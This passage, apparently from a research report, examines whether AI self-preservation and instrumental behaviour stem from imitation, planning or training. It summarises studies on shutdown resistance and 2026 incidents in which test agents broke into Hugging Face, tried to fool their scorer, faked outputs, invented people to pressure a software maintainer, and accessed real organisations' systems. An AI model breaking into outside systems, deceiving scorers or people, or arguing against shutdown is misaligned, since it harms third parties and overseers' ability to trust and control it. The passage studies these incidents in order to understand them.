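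The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. The examples raised the rate by six points in the situations they covered and not at all in the others. With two options per question, random answers would give 50%, so a score of 51% doesn't show a settled preference for misbehaviour.

All four models then went through the same further training, first on example answers and then on preferences between answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples chose it less often than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Some other ways of adding bad examples did produce a lasting increase in misaligned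 choices, so the effect may depend on when and how the examples are added.

The models tested were small and answered multiple-choice questions rather than taking actions as agents. The results make it more plausible that story repetition contributes to the behaviour in the blackmail scenario, but they don't show how much.

A model can also learn to argue against shutdown by imitating examples. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on written replies that object to shutdown, for example because unfinished work and what the model has learned about its user would be lost. Another model then talked to them in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and a judge scored the conversations for self-preserving reasoning or actions. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 because the model argued clearly for its continued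 operation, though it neither refused to comply nor deceived anyone.

A model that imitates gives the same reason a planner would give, but it has learned that reason from examples. So when Gemini writes that it must save its progress before a shutdown, its explanation supports the view that it is reasoning about its task but doesn't prove it. The evidence is stronger if the behaviour also stops when there is no progress to lose, as it did in Google DeepMind's test.

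### Before and after training for results

If resistance came only from training for results, base models would not show it. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, addresses a related question by comparing models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning with models trained on human feedback. Its test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios on topics such as shutdown, self-copying and deception. A judge model decides whether each reply shows convergent instrumental behaviour. Separately developed models differ in many ways besides their last stage of training, so later researchers have used the same scenarios to compare versions of one model.

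In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) compared base versions of Qwen3 with later versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. He added a short note to every scenario, instructing the model either to put completing its objective first and preserve its ability to act, or to be transparent and accept being overridden.

When the note encouraged such behaviour, the judge found it in 66% of the smaller base model's usable replies, 60% of the larger one's, and 72% to 82% of the trained successors'. When the note discouraged it, the judge found it in about a quarter of the base models' replies and 3% to 10% of the successors'.

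Training to predict text is therefore enough for a model to write such replies. Further training mainly made the models follow the note more closely, whichever note they were given. The high rates partly measure how closely the models follow instructions, since the first note asked for something close to the behaviour the judge was looking for. Hoscilowicz didn't test the models without a note, so his results don't show which ones would behave this way unprompted.

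Alparslan and colleagues used the original scenarios without such notes and followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, 25.0% of its replies showed the behaviour. The share rose to 38.2% after preference training and 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, at step 200, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% after fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end, though the researchers did not test the stages in between.

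The early peak is uncertain because it is based on only 76 scenarios (95% confidence interval 34% to 58%) and the two judge models agreed on only 55% of the replies at that stage. The evidence for the final fall is better. The judges agreed on 88% of the final replies, and the final model no longer showed the behaviour in 13 of the 19 scenarios where the fine-tuned model had shown it, while showing it in only three new ones.

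The model wrote fewer such replies after the stage that trained it most directly for results. It may reason this way less often, or it may only write such reasoning down less often. Either way, the drop contradicts the simple prediction that training for results always increases the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about training in which self-preservation would increase the reward, because a correct answer in mathematics or programming receives the same reward whether or not the model would resist being switched off.

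## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They may have sought this access because it served their task, because they were copying a pattern, or because training had rewarded similar behaviour. More than one of these explanations can be true, and they are hard to separate because researchers cannot rerun an incident with one detail changed, as they can with a laboratory test of shutdown resistance.

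The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specific flaw to break into software and retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

About 1,200 agents began exchanging messages through a shared software service, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 95% of the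 agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

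Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed the scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify them if they had not used the intended flaw. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI wasn't running this check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

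This mistake is useful evidence because a planner with an inaccurate world model would behave this way. The attack could not have improved the agents' scores, but it made sense given what they believed about the scorer.

The investigators had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
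|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly because of the scorer, and about 30% mainly because of solutions or other agents' records, though the investigators found these reasons hard to tell apart. OpenAI and the investigators disagree less than they first appear to, because both attribute the break-in to the agents trying to pass the test.

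The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials in general came closest to having a convergent instrumental goal. Agents often attacked without a clear idea of how it would help, looking for anything useful. A planner might gather access for that reason, but so might a system that had learned in training to look for access whenever it got stuck. The agents also had very similar final goals, since each was trying to get a passing score on a hacking task, so their behaviour is little evidence of whether systems with very different goals would converge on the same instrumental goals.

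### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail, to get information for the other agents. One still had a large budget but believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Similarly, the warehouse robot would have no reason to cover its switch if it learned that none of its remaining deliveries would count.

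Another agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. This resembles the case of the robot that expects an equally good replacement to take over.

These cases are evidence against a strong desire to keep running for its own sake. They are weaker evidence about whether the model would resist deletion, since these experiments only put individual runs at risk. Agents also often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, which doesn't fit the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to unofficial channels.

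### Trusting what the agents wrote

Most of the evidence about motives comes from reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts containing this reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. OpenAI could also examine the models' training.

There is some reason to trust the written reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, which should reduce the pressure on models to make it look good. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and then worked on ways to do so.

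About 7% of the transcripts contained output that agents had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could have missed subtler ones. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though some of the agents ran on that model. It often adopted the agent's point of view uncritically, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check the labels in the table closely.

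Even in an accurate transcript, an agent's stated reason may be one the model learned to give, so it helps to check whether the agent loses interest in something that is no longer useful. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had to attack. After other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in those systems. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped running.

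A direct test would be to tell new agents that the scorer does not check how they got the flag and see whether they still attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not try this on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI found direct evidence that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents also became more likely to probe systems outside their task. The research model had been in training when agents could already reach the internet and leave each other messages in ways OpenAI had not intended.

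The reactive warehouse robot learned to cover its switch in much the same way. But the agents did more than repeat what had worked before. For example, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. Just before submitting its work, another agent wrote that an experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%, so it abandoned the experiment. The warehouse planner made the same kind of comparison between 9 and 7.5. Most likely, training strengthened a general tendency to look for access, and the agents then worked out how to use it in a new situation.

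Copying also played a part, most clearly when agents copied each other. More than 90% of the 533 established users of the message board joined the attack. One recognised that the attack was out of bounds but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Imitation learning is different because it would have shaped the model long before the test. The model may have learned many of its methods from human accounts of hacking, but we can't tell from a transcript which methods it had read about and which it worked out for itself.

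A rise in cheating during training also doesn't show what the same model would have done without reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tasks to versions of the model from before that stage. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how training produced the behaviour, so that part of the explanation depends on OpenAI's analysis. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to check whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs.

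### Counting the runs

The Hugging Face investigation doesn't show how often agents behave this way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators studied those that used the message board. The agents also influenced each other, so the 700 attackers can't be counted as independent cases.

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers all 122 runs of a similar exercise with seven models. The models all had internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

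In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI concluded that the agent did this to complete its task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The agents did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems.

Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do such things. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

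Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were looking for a hidden piece of data in what they had been told was a simulation.

One of these runs contains an unusually clear example of an instrumental goal. Mythos 5 set out to publish some software as part of its attack. It needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried to get money to pay for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that didn't require one and went ahead. It sought money only as a means of publishing the software. A system that imitated a determined human hacker well might have taken the same steps.

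### Were the tests to blame?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Claude therefore had some reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

Faulty tests also contributed to the other incidents. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has ever solved make up 22% of the set, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they could not succeed without going beyond the intended task.

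This explains why the agents looked for another route, but it doesn't fully explain why they took one that was out of bounds. The models in *Instrumental Choices* were more likely to break a rule when the permitted route was useless, as a planner would be. But an agent could instead stop and report the problem. Only a handful of the Hugging Face transcripts show an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none did. In some of AISI's runs, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI described its agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

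Better instructions might still prevent much of this behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the situation, but because OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, the result doesn't show which made the difference.

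The three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs but did not stop. In two of those runs, this was because it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026. An internal research model assumed for most of its run that its targets were simulated, but stopped when it concluded that the system it had broken into was real.
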